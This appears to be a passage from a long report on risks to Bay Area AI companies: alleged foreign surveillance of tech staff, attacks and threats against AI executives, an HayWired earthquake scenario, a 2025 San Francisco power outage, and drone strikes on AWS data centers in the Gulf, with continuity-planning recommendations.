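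A company can instead look at individual risk factors, regardless of nationality. It can require all staff with access to sensitive systems to disclose outside jobs, foreign funding and approaches from foreign officials, and then verify some of the answers. Such a check might have caught Ding while he was running a startup in China on the side. The company can also offer confidential help to employees whose relatives are under pressure, so that they can report threats without ending their careers. These checks cost money and intrude on privacy, and a determined spy will lie on the form. They also work badly if the company applies them only to foreign staff, because employees who feel under suspicion are less likely to report the first suspicious call.

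## Surveillance of and attacks on people who work at AI companies

On November 18, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen accused of watching and following employees of a technology and defense company in Silicon Valley. He was an outsider, so the checks that might have caught Ding at Google would not have caught him. Seven months earlier, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Guards and cameras at a company's offices do not protect its employees when they are commuting, in cafes or at home.

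### The surveillance charges in Palo Alto

According to the Department of Justice press release *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), D'iu is charged with conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and identity document fraud. Recruiters allegedly found him through Telegram, and he entered the United States unlawfully in the summer of 2026. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said the Russian government had allegedly recruited, directed and funded him. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, said the motive was the company's help to Ukraine in its war with Russia.

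Prosecutors have not named the company. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces and other large customers. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, but its Palo Alto office is in the middle of the corridor, and the alleged method doesn't depend on what the company makes.

According to the court papers, as Martin relays them, D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés a short walk from the office. He also allegedly carried or left equipment near the office that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from any employees in range. The handlers allegedly sent him profiles of particular employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses", and told him to check who lived at those addresses. Prosecutors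 did not say in the filings whether he obtained any employee data.

The case came to light because D'iu allegedly followed a woman by car on September 3 for nearly 30 miles, from the Palo Alto office toward San Francisco, until she called 911. He told officers he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed cars, went to Nevada and later came back to continue his assignments, according to Miller in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. FBI agents searched his home in October. He first appeared in court on November 2, and prosecutors filed the indictment on November 17, according to KQED's *Russian Spy Stalked Palo Alto Techies for 'the Motherland,' Federal Prosecutors Say*.

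The evidence that D'iu followed people looks stronger than the evidence about who sent him. Palantir's cameras recorded his rented car outside the office on the days before the chase. Much of the reported evidence of Russia's role consists of D'iu's account that his handlers told him he was working for "the Motherland" and the FBI's view that the pattern fits Russian intelligence. He may not know who his handlers were, because they were strangers who gave him orders on Telegram. This could matter at trial. The FBI agent Winston Wong wrote in his sworn statement to the court, *Criminal Complaint* (2026), that the law defines a foreign agent as someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The charge carries up to ten years in prison and doesn't require prosecutors to show that he stole anything.

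### Why it helps a watcher when targets are close together

Watching people in person is expensive to set up. D'iu allegedly received $45,000 in cash, along with equipment and forged documents, for work that Wong dates from about July 31 to October 8. Once a watcher has a car and a place to live, watching a second person adds little expense if that person is a short drive away.

Photographing screens in cafés depends even more on employees being concentrated in one place. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in five at a café beside the office works for the company. A watcher who photographs ten customers' screens there will capture two employees' screens on average. If the same employees were scattered across a large city and made up one café customer in 500, he would need about 50 visits to capture one. Someone who has no particular employee in mind therefore has to go where employees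 gather. The same is true of equipment that collects data from whoever is in range.

Someone who has a target's name and home address has much less need for AI workers to be concentrated in one place. Wong gives an earlier example that involved no cluster of companies. In 2020, a Mexican citizen went to Miami to find one person's car and note its license plate and where it was parked, for someone he believed to be a Russian official.

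Most of the watcher's advantage in the Palo Alto case also came from one company's staff gathering around their own office, which they would do in any city. Staff at an isolated campus might be even easier to watch, since everyone in the only nearby lunch place would work for the company, although a stranger would be more noticeable. The corridor gives a watcher more targets to choose from. Someone based in Palo Alto can reach the offices of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic within about an hour, so the same person and car could be used against a different company the next week.

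Relocation is the obvious remedy, and Palantir tried part of it, though for other reasons, when it moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020. In 2026 the alleged handlers still sent their man to Palo Alto because many of the company's employees had remained there.

The companies' proximity can also help their security teams. Police initially received the woman's 911 call as a stalking complaint, and Palantir's footage then showed two other occasions when D'iu may have tried to follow employees. If someone followed employees at several companies, each company would see only one such incident, and none would seem significant until the security teams compared notes.

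### Nvidia's inquiry into its chief executive

Foreign intelligence services also approach people, including senior executives, through friendship, business and romance. On November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Two days later Nvidia named Joon Kim, a former acting US Attorney in New York, to run the investigation.

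Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. That week, President Trump said the FBI was investigating romantic and business ties between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*. Alice Huang, who is not related to him, is a former chief executive of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Nvidia's announcements of the inquiry do not name her or any foreign country.

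Officials' statements about Megaspeed concern chips. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating since 2024 whether advanced chips went to places barred by US export controls. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government has stressed that its investigation of Alice Huang is not about espionage. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

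Nvidia's board then reinstated Huang on November 23, only days after its chair had said it did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). In its announcement, Nvidia said that the directors were satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. The committee's investigation continues.

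The directors therefore decided that Huang was safe to employ before their own investigators had reported on whether he had disclosed anything. They may have had good reasons, since the government can have information that it won't publish. But their confidence in employing him doesn't establish whether he had already disclosed secrets, and a planner should treat that question as open.

The corridor seems to have had little to do with this, since Megaspeed is on the other side of the Pacific and the head of a company like Nvidia meets customers and officials all over the world. The case is more relevant to continuity planning. Nvidia was suddenly without its chief executive for eleven days, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, ran the company in the meantime. A company whose founder makes every large decision would have had a harder time.

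### Training staff to recognize an approach

OpenAI gives its staff counterintelligence training, which teaches them to recognize and report attempts by foreign intelligence services to watch or recruit them. Such courses usually cover flattering invitations to speak abroad, consultants who offer too much money for an easy report, new friends who keep asking about one part of an employee's work, and how to handle a company laptop while traveling. Employees also learn whom to tell about a suspicious contact, and that telling someone will not count against them.

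The last part of the course, on reporting odd conversations, is probably the most useful. Few engineers can tell a spy from an ordinary recruiter, but they only need to mention an odd conversation to someone who may have heard about four others like it. The GE engineer in Ohio who cooperated with the FBI against Xu Yanjun helped investigators far more than an engineer who merely declined the next invitation would have.

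Nobody has published good evidence on how well such training works at AI companies, and results from phishing training are discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system through eight months of fake scam emails. Training lowered the share of people who fell for them by less than two percentage points. Employees have more time to remember their training with a recruiter, who may take months, than with a scam email, which catches a busy person in a few seconds. Still, relying on training alone is risky because it is the least tested of a company's defenses.

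Training also has to cover top executives. An employee can report worries about a colleague to the security team, but that team may work for the chief executive, which makes it hard to report worries about him. Nvidia is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee, and a separate committee of independent directors will oversee national security risks. Other companies could adopt both arrangements without waiting for a scandal.

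### The attacks at Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outer gate. Police and prosecutors say he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Officers arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

State prosecutors charged him with crimes including attempted murder and attempted arson. Federal prosecutors charged him with trying to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered weapon. The state case depends largely on whether prosecutors can prove he meant to kill someone, which attempted murder requires. His public defender argued in April that prosecutors had overcharged what was at most a property crime, committed by a young man in a mental health crisis. Federal prosecutors pointed to a document he allegedly carried,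 which attacked AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

The list is directly relevant to clustering. The man allegedly went from a chief executive's home to the company's headquarters in about an hour, and someone with the same intentions and more time could have reached other companies as well. But he had come from Texas, and an attacker willing to travel that far for a particular person would presumably have gone to Denver or Boston if that person had been there.

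Two days after the fire, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun near Altman's home. The accusations in the two incidents are different, although news reports linked them. California's negligent discharge law covers firing a gun in a way that could injure someone, whether or not the shooter aimed at a house or knew who lived there. Counting the second incident as an attack on an AI executive would go beyond what police alleged when they made the arrests.

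### Threats and protest

Ordinary staff get threats too. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported threats against people who work at Anthropic. An engineer or receptionist who is threatened has no bodyguard, and their name may be public on a professional networking site.

Most threats are never carried out, and many attackers send no threat beforehand. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999), a study for the US Secret Service, examined 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the country since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Far more had talked about attacking to someone else, such as a relative or friend, or had written about it in a diary. The people around an attacker therefore often know something, but a security team that only reads the company's hostile mail will miss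 most of the dangerous people.

This is one practical reason to distinguish peaceful protest from violence. San Francisco has had many protests against AI companies. In September 2025 an activist held a weeks-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and members of a group called Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI. Blocking a door is illegal and a nuisance to the people inside, but it isn't an attack on them.

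In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man who had been part of Stop AI. The group said it had warned the police and the AI companies about him. Activists had noticed the change in him before any guard could have. They are less likely to give such warnings if the companies and the police treat every protester as a suspect.

People who think a company is endangering the public have a right to protest outside its office, where the decisions are made. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful models, condemned the April firebombing. A planner who counts its marches as security incidents will record an increase that reflects only growing controversy over AI.

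The clustering of AI companies makes protest easier because marchers can visit several offices in an afternoon. These protests inconvenience the companies, but they are one of the few ways the public can object to the whole industry in person.

### Anthropic's work-from-home order

In August 2026 Anthropic ordered staff to work from home because security guards might go on strike. Managers evidently thought that the company could run for a while with its offices empty, and that this was safer than having staff there without guards. The company could plausibly run this way because nearly half its staff are outside the Bay Area.

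It was an easy test, though. Managers had warning, everyone's home still had power and a network connection, and staff could phone each other. An order like this can show that a company can work day to day without its offices, but not how it would manage if staff were injured or needed somewhere to sleep, or whether research would slow after several months without people meeting.

A guard strike is an overlooked risk that AI companies share. Many office guards in San Francisco work for outside contractors, and one union bargains with several of those contractors together, so a strike can take guards away from rival AI companies on the same day. A company whose backup plan is to call another contractor might find that its neighbors have already hired the available guards. This is a mild form of correlated risk, and a planner could reduce it with little effort by asking the companies who guards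 their buildings and whom they would call next.

Working from home also moves some of the danger to employees' homes. The alleged handlers in the Palo Alto case wanted home addresses as well as office habits. An employee at home has no guard in the lobby and may be overheard talking about work on a balcony. Companies can make their most sensitive systems reachable only from guarded offices, but then that work stops whenever the offices close. If they open those systems to people at home, a thief has hundreds more places to try. A company should decide which work people may do from home before the next strike, because it will have little time to decide afterward.

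### What dispersal would change for staff

If OpenAI moved half its San Francisco staff to offices in three other cities, a watcher in California could reach only half as many of them, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted to watch the rest would have to pay for more people. A credible threat against one building would shut one office instead of most of the company. If senior staff worked in all four cities, no single attacker could reach most of them in a morning. The biggest benefit is that the company would be more likely to keep working after an attack.

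Individual employees gain less, because someone who works in a new office of 300 people still has a commute, a home address and a favorite café. In a smaller city, the AI company may be the best-known employer, so neighbors will know who works there, and the local police may never have handled a foreign surveillance case. Small offices also tend to have smaller security budgets.

Hostility to AI also extends beyond the corridor. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor and left a note opposing data centers. The councilor had supported one. As companies build in more places, more people outside San Francisco will become publicly associated with the industry in their own communities.

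Executives would gain the least from moving out of the Bay Area. Sam Altman's face and opinions are widely known, and he would be a public figure wherever he lived. Executives can also be attacked while traveling. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in Manhattan. Thompson lived and worked in Minnesota and had come to New York to meet investors. Executives of AI companies travel at least as much, and their speaking engagements are often announced weeks ahead.

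Companies protect their top executives with guards, drivers and secure homes, which work in any city but are expensive. In 2023, Meta set its security allowance for Mark Zuckerberg and his family at $14 million a year. No company can protect thousands of employees this way, so ordinary staff need cheaper measures, such as a 24-hour phone line, help with frightening messages, and a ride home after a threat.

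Making home addresses harder to find would probably help more AI company employees than moving would. Both the Palo Alto case and the April firebombing allegedly involved lists of where people lived. California residents can now use a single request to have every registered data broker, the firms that collect and sell personal details, delete their data. The request doesn't cover property records and other public files, so a determined searcher may still find an address. An employer could file the request for every employee who agrees, and pay for the follow-up, for far less than a new office would cost.

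## What a magnitude 7 earthquake on the Hayward Fault would do

A large earthquake would disrupt every company in the corridor within the same minute, while a stalker or a firebomber threatens a few people at one company. The best guide to what would follow an earthquake is HayWired, a three-volume study led by the US Geological Survey (USGS). It estimates the consequences of a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake centered in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco.

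HayWired describes in detail one of many possible earthquakes. Each would damage different places and hurt different businesses (Wein, 2021, *Overview of the HayWired Scenario Societal-Consequences Volume*). The study did not model AI companies, so the claims about them below are inferred from its general results.

### How likely a large earthquake is

*Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (USGS, 2016) gives the often-quoted 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater somewhere in the region during those 30 years. Nearly 13 of those years have now passed without one.

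In September 2026, USGS updated its estimate at the request of the San Francisco Chronicle and put the chance of a major Bay Area earthquake in the next 30 years at 74.1 percent, according to The Inertia. The estimate rose because stress keeps building on faults that haven't slipped. The Hayward Fault, together with the Rodgers Creek Fault to its north, is the most likely source, at 34.3 percent, according to White (2026), in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*. The San Andreas Fault had the largest increase, from 21.9 to 25.5 percent.

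Anthropic's lease on its San Francisco tower runs for 13 years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of a magnitude 6.7 or greater earthquake somewhere in the region during that lease would be about 44 percent, and the chance of one on the Hayward and Rodgers Creek faults would be about 17 percent. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake like the one in the HayWired scenario, which would release nearly three times as much energy as a 6.7, is less likely than that.

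A large earthquake on the San Andreas Fault would probably shake most of the AI companies' offices harder than the HayWired earthquake would. The San Andreas runs down the Peninsula, a few miles from Menlo Park and Palo Alto, while the Hayward Fault is across the bay from the companies.

### How the researchers built the scenario

The Hayward Fault passes through Berkeley, Oakland, Hayward and Fremont. It produces a damaging earthquake about every 150 years, most recently in 1868, according to *Labor market risks of a magnitude-6.8 Hayward Fault earthquake* (Holden, Luo and colleagues, 2016). In the HayWired scenario, the earthquake strikes at 4:18 p.m. on Wednesday, April 18, 2018, when many people would still be at work.

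In the scenario, the fault breaks along about 52 miles, and in places the ground on one side moves more than six feet past the other. The shaking calculated from this rupture is strong enough to cause damage across about 19,000 square miles, including almost all the built-up land around the bay. The scenario also maps where the shaking would set off landslides or *liquefaction*, in which wet, sandy soil behaves like a liquid and can no longer support buildings and pipes. Much of the soil along the edge of the bay is wet and sandy.

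The study also models two years of aftershocks, including 16 of magnitude 5 or greater. Several shake some places harder than the main earthquake does. The study's telecommunications chapter, from USGS, maps aftershock shaking in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, which contain Menlo Park, Palo Alto and Mountain View. Companies in the southern half of the corridor could therefore suffer new damage after starting repairs.

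Engineers used these maps to estimate the damage:

- About 800 people die, and the shaking injures about 16,000 more, or 18,000 with liquefaction included.
- Rescuers may have to free 2,400 people from collapsed buildings and more than 22,000 from stalled elevators.
- Large fires break out while many water mains are broken. Wein puts their number at about 400, and a summary of the engineering volume, USGS's *The HayWired earthquake scenario* (2021), at about 450. They burn as much floor space as 52,000 houses contain and could kill hundreds of people.
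- Property damage and direct business losses exceed $82 billion, and the fires add almost $30 billion. Insurance covers only 10 to 20 percent of the property losses.

The damage could force more than 720,000 people from their homes. The study's upper figure, 1.45 million, counts everyone living in areas with heavy damage to apartment buildings, many of whom might leave later as services stayed off. More than 170,000 homes would be damaged badly enough that inspectors might limit or forbid their use.

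Many buildings that keep their occupants alive would still be unusable. The building code is meant to prevent deaths, but it allows damage that makes a building unsafe to enter. USGS estimates that if every building in the region met the current code, about one in 250 could collapse, one in 20 could be too dangerous to enter, and inspectors might limit the use of nearly one in five. Spending 1 percent more on construction could raise the share of usable buildings from 75 to 95 percent.

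### How hard the corridor would shake

More than half of the building damage would be in Alameda County, which includes Oakland. The corridor would have less damage, but still a serious amount. Holden and colleagues, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared a map of shaking from a slightly smaller Hayward earthquake, magnitude 6.8, with the locations of employers in 2014. They counted the jobs in places with very strong or severe shaking, enough to cause moderate to heavy damage.

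| Where the jobs are | Share of jobs in very strong or severe shaking |
| --- | --- |
| Alameda County (Oakland) | 87% |
| Santa Clara County (Mountain View, Palo Alto, Santa Clara) | 50% |
| San Francisco | 47% |
| San Mateo County (Menlo Park) | 31% |
| Information industry, six counties | 71% |

The information industry includes software publishers and internet companies, so its high share suggests that AI companies are heavily exposed too. But the figures measure only exposure, and many businesses in a badly shaken area would reopen within days. The figures also predate nearly all of today's AI offices. The table leaves out San Francisco's higher spending on earthquake safety, which is an advantage. Since the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, the city has spent more than four times as much per resident as Alameda, Contra Costa and Santa Clara counties, according to USGS's *The HayWired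 Earthquake Scenario* (2021), a fact sheet on the third volume.

### Power, water, transport and communications

The next table lists repair times from Wein and the USGS fact sheet. The likely effects on an AI company, in the last column, are inferences.

| Service | Time to restore | Likely effect on an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone and internet | Days to weeks | Staff cannot log in or find one another |
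| Fuel | At least 10 days | Office generators may run dry |
| Electric power | Weeks, up to a month | Offices and homes depend on backup power |
| Water | 6 weeks on average in the East Bay, up to 6 months for some | Staff leave homes that are otherwise sound |
| Gas | Months | Homes lack heat and hot water |
| Highway bridges | Months | Commutes become very long |
| Some East Bay stations of BART, the regional rail system | Years | Staff across the bay lose their train |

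Telecommunications have the worst initial outages but recover soonest. In the study's worst case, networks in Alameda County initially carry only 7 percent of the calls and data that people try to send. That case assumes that damage halves the network's capacity, more than three quarters of customers lose power, people use their phones ten times as much as usual, and the equipment has no backup power. Backup power helps, but batteries last less than a day and generators run for three days at most. Crews then need two to seven days to bring fuel and portable equipment to failed sites.

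Some of the damage to communications infrastructure would take longer to work around. Hundreds of fiber-optic cables cross the Hayward Fault. Eleven (27 percent) of the region's internet exchange points, the buildings where separate networks connect and pass traffic to each other, are in areas of especially intense shaking. Some local data centers stand on ground that could liquefy, and each aftershock would add to the damage. But USGS expects power cuts to knock out more equipment than the shaking does, so companies can prevent much of the failure with batteries, generators and a supply of fuel.

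The third volume also estimates that California would lose $44.2 billion of output in the first six months, about 4 percent of its economy. Failures of water, power and telecommunications would cause about $1.4 billion of that loss, and property damage would cause most of the rest. Businesses could cut the loss to about $25 billion by moving work elsewhere, changing suppliers and catching up later with overtime.

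The study's figures are for the whole economy, so they probably understate how much network and power failures would matter to OpenAI or Anthropic, and overstate how much damaged offices would. A factory with a collapsed roof stops producing even if it has power. An AI company can do without a particular building for months, though its staff can do almost nothing without electricity and a network connection.

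### What would happen at the AI companies

If the HayWired earthquake struck on a working afternoon in 2026, staff would leave their offices, and most could not return until engineers had inspected the buildings. USGS estimates that older steel-frame office towers in downtown San Francisco could stay closed for up to 10 months. Whether that estimate applies to the 27-story tower Anthropic leased in January depends on the tower's design and any strengthening work. OpenAI has much of its space in Mission Bay, which is built on filled-in land that can liquefy, although newer buildings there stand on deep foundations.

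A sound building can also close because the buildings around it are unsafe. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, authorities fenced off much of the city center, and part of the cordon stayed up for more than two years. A similar cordon in San Francisco could shut several AI companies out of their offices at once.

The earthquake would probably kill few staff. The 800 deaths from shaking amount to about one in every 10,000 residents. At that rate, a company with 1,300 local employees, as Anthropic had in January, would most likely have no deaths. About three employees would be injured. But there is a small chance that an office would collapse, which could kill a large part of a research team.

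Customers in other parts of the world might notice nothing on the first day. The models run mostly in distant data centers, which have their own copies of the weights and whose staff and power supplies would be unaffected. Training could also continue for a while. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training one large model on about 16,000 chips. Training stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, but software restarted it without significant human help all but three times.

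A frontier model could plausibly run or train for a week or two with little attention from staff in San Francisco. The danger is that something unusual goes wrong during that time. A faulty update might need reversing, or a customer might find a way around the safeguards. Responding would require someone with both the skill to fix the problem and the authority to switch a model off. At OpenAI and Anthropic, many of those people would be looking for their families or have no phone service.

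The earthquake would also disrupt security work. Guards and security engineers would be dealing with damage to their own homes, and managers would have to approve emergency access for people working from unfamiliar places. Spies and criminals on other continents would still have power and working networks. Companies therefore need security staff outside the region who can monitor their systems without help from headquarters.

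Research would probably slow the most. The companies might lose most of the first two weeks and work below their usual pace for months, as staff dealt with repairs, closed schools and temporary housing. This is a guess, since nobody has modeled it. No company could recover just by spending more, because its rivals would be trying to hire the same building inspectors and rent the same generators and temporary offices. Google could shift some work to its researchers in London, and developers in Seattle, Paris and China would carry on as before.

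### Whether staff could work from anywhere

AI companies may lose less than this suggests, because their staff can do most of their work from home. Technology companies worked this way for long periods during the COVID-19 pandemic. In HayWired's model, interrupted commutes cause more job losses on the Peninsula and in the South Bay than damaged buildings do. HayWired assumes less remote work than companies managed in the pandemic, so losses from interrupted commutes should be smaller at a company whose staff can work from home.

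But the pandemic left homes, power lines and networks intact. Wein warns that measures that worked well then may be much harder to use amid widespread physical damage. About 595,000 employees, or 14 percent of the region's workforce, live or work in the areas with the heaviest damage. The same share of Anthropic's 1,300 local staff would be about 180 people, though the number may be lower because most of those areas are across the bay. Other staff might have sound homes but lack power or water, and many parents would have children out of school.

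Staff could work from a hotel in Sacramento or an office in Seattle, but they probably couldn't get there in the first few days. Liquefaction is the main threat to the region's three international airports. Landslides and movement along the fault could block roads leading east, and the safest way out of Oakland might be west over the bay bridges. Staff would also be competing with other people leaving for fuel and hotel rooms.

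The case for remote work is much stronger by the third week, when phone and internet service would be back in most places and people with money could have moved somewhere with water. The objection is therefore reasonable for an outage that lasts months, but weak for the first two weeks, when a company would most need quick decisions.

People who leave may also stay away. HayWired counts about 113,000 young renters with moderate or high incomes among the groups most likely to leave, and many AI researchers fit that description. It also models a scenario in which large technology employers move substantial operations out of the region. In that scenario, the recession after the earthquake lengthens to six or seven years, and the region never returns to its earlier growth path. An earthquake could thus spread out the AI industry without any government planning it, and the companies' existing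 offices elsewhere would grow first.

### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

San Francisco had some of these problems on a small scale on Saturday, December 20, 2025. Shortly after 1 p.m., equipment failed and caught fire at a substation belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the region's main power company. At the peak, about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to PG&E (2025). That was about 30 percent of the city, according to CBS News' *PG&E power outage in San Francisco affecting over 100,000 customers* (2025). PG&E restored power to about 80 percent of the affected customers within 13 hours and to the last at 4:31 a.m. on December 23, a little over 63 hours after the failure.

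PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) traces the fire to an insulating board behind a circuit breaker. Metal parts of the breaker had probably been touching the edges of holes in the board. Moisture and dirt helped current leak across the board's surface until the insulation failed, causing an *arc flash*, a violent electrical discharge through the air. A heater meant to keep the cabinet dry was probably off, because its wiring let it run only when both of the cabinet's breakers were open. PG&E had photographed damage to the board in early November. Exponent has not yet explained why the company's maintenance did not prevent the failure.

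The same substation had burned exactly 22 years earlier, on December 20, 2003. That fire cut power to more than 100,000 customers, and PG&E took two hours to call the fire department, according to *The Mission Substation Fire And Outage* from the CPUC, the state's utility regulator. At a city hearing on the 2025 failure, the fire department said it had only paper maps of the substation (ABC7 News, *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*, 2026). During that failure, hospitals ran on generators and firefighters changed how they responded to calls.

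PG&E did not publish a list of the businesses that lost power, and most offices were empty on the Saturday before Christmas. Among AI companies, the outage most clearly affected Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent. Its cars stopped in intersections where the traffic lights were dark. Service was still suspended across the Bay Area the next morning, KQED reported, although most of the region had not lost power.

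Waymo later explained that its cars could cross such intersections by themselves but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. A frontier AI company could have the same problem. Its models may need human help so rarely that a small team is enough on an ordinary day, but after an earthquake they could need it in several places at once while half the team is out of reach.

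In other ways the power failure was much easier to handle than an earthquake would be. Roads and homes were undamaged, and people could drive a few miles to a neighborhood with electricity. PG&E sent every available engineer and electrician into San Francisco. After a HayWired earthquake it would need them in several counties at once, and some of them would have lost their homes.

### What the companies disclose

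American public companies must tell investors about their main business risks. Nvidia's annual reports, for example, warn that its headquarters and part of its research are near major earthquake faults. Anthropic prepared a risk section for its planned share sale. The cover of the latest version of its filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, lists the outside lawyers working on the sale. They are in Palo Alto and Redwood City, so an earthquake could cut off the company and its lawyers at the same time.

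Documents like these are a poor guide to continuity planning. Companies use them to warn investors that an earthquake could interrupt the business, but don't have to disclose in them how many engineers outside California could restart a service, or when those engineers last tried. Private companies don't have to publish even the warning. Business customers can sometimes learn more from outside auditors' reports, which OpenAI and Anthropic share under confidentiality terms. These reports can cover whether a company has a recovery plan and tests it.

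The best public account of such testing in the corridor is Google's, from 2012. *Weathering the Unexpected*, by Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, describes yearly exercises lasting several days in which Google deliberately shut down systems and pretended that whole offices were unreachable. The exercises were meant to expose weaknesses, including jobs that only one person knew how to do. Google was then mainly a search and advertising company, and the account doesn't show whether its AI researchers could now train a model without Mountain View.

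OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published nothing as detailed. Outsiders don't know who would take charge if the executives were unreachable, or whether staff elsewhere have the access they would need. Neither became clear when Anthropic ordered staff to work from home in August. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a list of the people who can switch a model off would help an attacker.

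A government could ask for the answers in confidence, and should ask several companies at once, because each plan may look sensible by itself while depending on the same fuel supplier or block of hotel rooms as the others. The government could also ask each company to run its services for two days without any help from staff in the Bay Area. This test would show which jobs nobody elsewhere can do, and would cost far less than moving a headquarters.

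## Drone strikes on Amazon data centers, and where frontier computing is located

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the Persian Gulf region run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. Amazon's headquarters in Seattle was out of range. An earthquake on the Hayward Fault would have the opposite effect, cutting off many of the people who run AI models but leaving most of their computers working.

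The damaged sites served banks and other businesses in the region, and there is no public evidence that anyone trained frontier models there. But frontier models run in similar buildings, and the strikes are the best evidence so far of how such buildings hold up in a war.

### The damage and the outages

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, AWS said in a statement carried by Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression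 systems ruined more equipment.

AWS divides each of its regions into *availability zones*, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, customers can keep running their services in the others. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Three large UAE banks, the ride and delivery service Careem and two payments firms reported disruptions.

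This design works well against accidents. Suppose each zone has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are unrelated, at least two of the three zones will fail in the same week about 3 times in 10,000 weeks. But an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day, so this calculation doesn't apply to attacks. Amazon had kept the buildings apart so that one fire or flood couldn't reach them all, but they were all within range of the same drones.

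At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several months and had suspended billing (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then, its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out.

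Some of the damage in Bahrain may have come from Iranian attacks after March 1. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed an Amazon facility there, and Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. In July the Guard claimed another strike, with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor the two governments had responded when Euronews published *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

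### Why Iran said it attacked them

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Guard had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security finds this puzzling, since a strike is a poor way to learn what is inside a building. The stated purpose is also legally backward, because an attacker has to establish that a target is military before striking it.

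A simpler version of Iran's argument, that the American military uses AWS, is true. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites several news organizations' reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and choosing targets during the war. An Iranian officer who read those reports could have linked a frontier AI company in San Francisco to an Amazon building across the Gulf.

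No public evidence shows that these particular buildings did such work, and American rules make it unlikely that they did the most sensitive kind. Cloud companies must generally keep the U.S. military's data inside the United States or on U.S. military bases unless an official authorizes an exception. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, however, thought some contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites.

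Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike a data center only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. The test applies to the individual building, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough to make a data center a lawful target. If these buildings did no military work and were not about to, the strikes were unlawful. If they did some military work, lawyers disagree about how much weight the attacker must give to civilian servers in the same halls. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count harm to the civilian parts against the attack.

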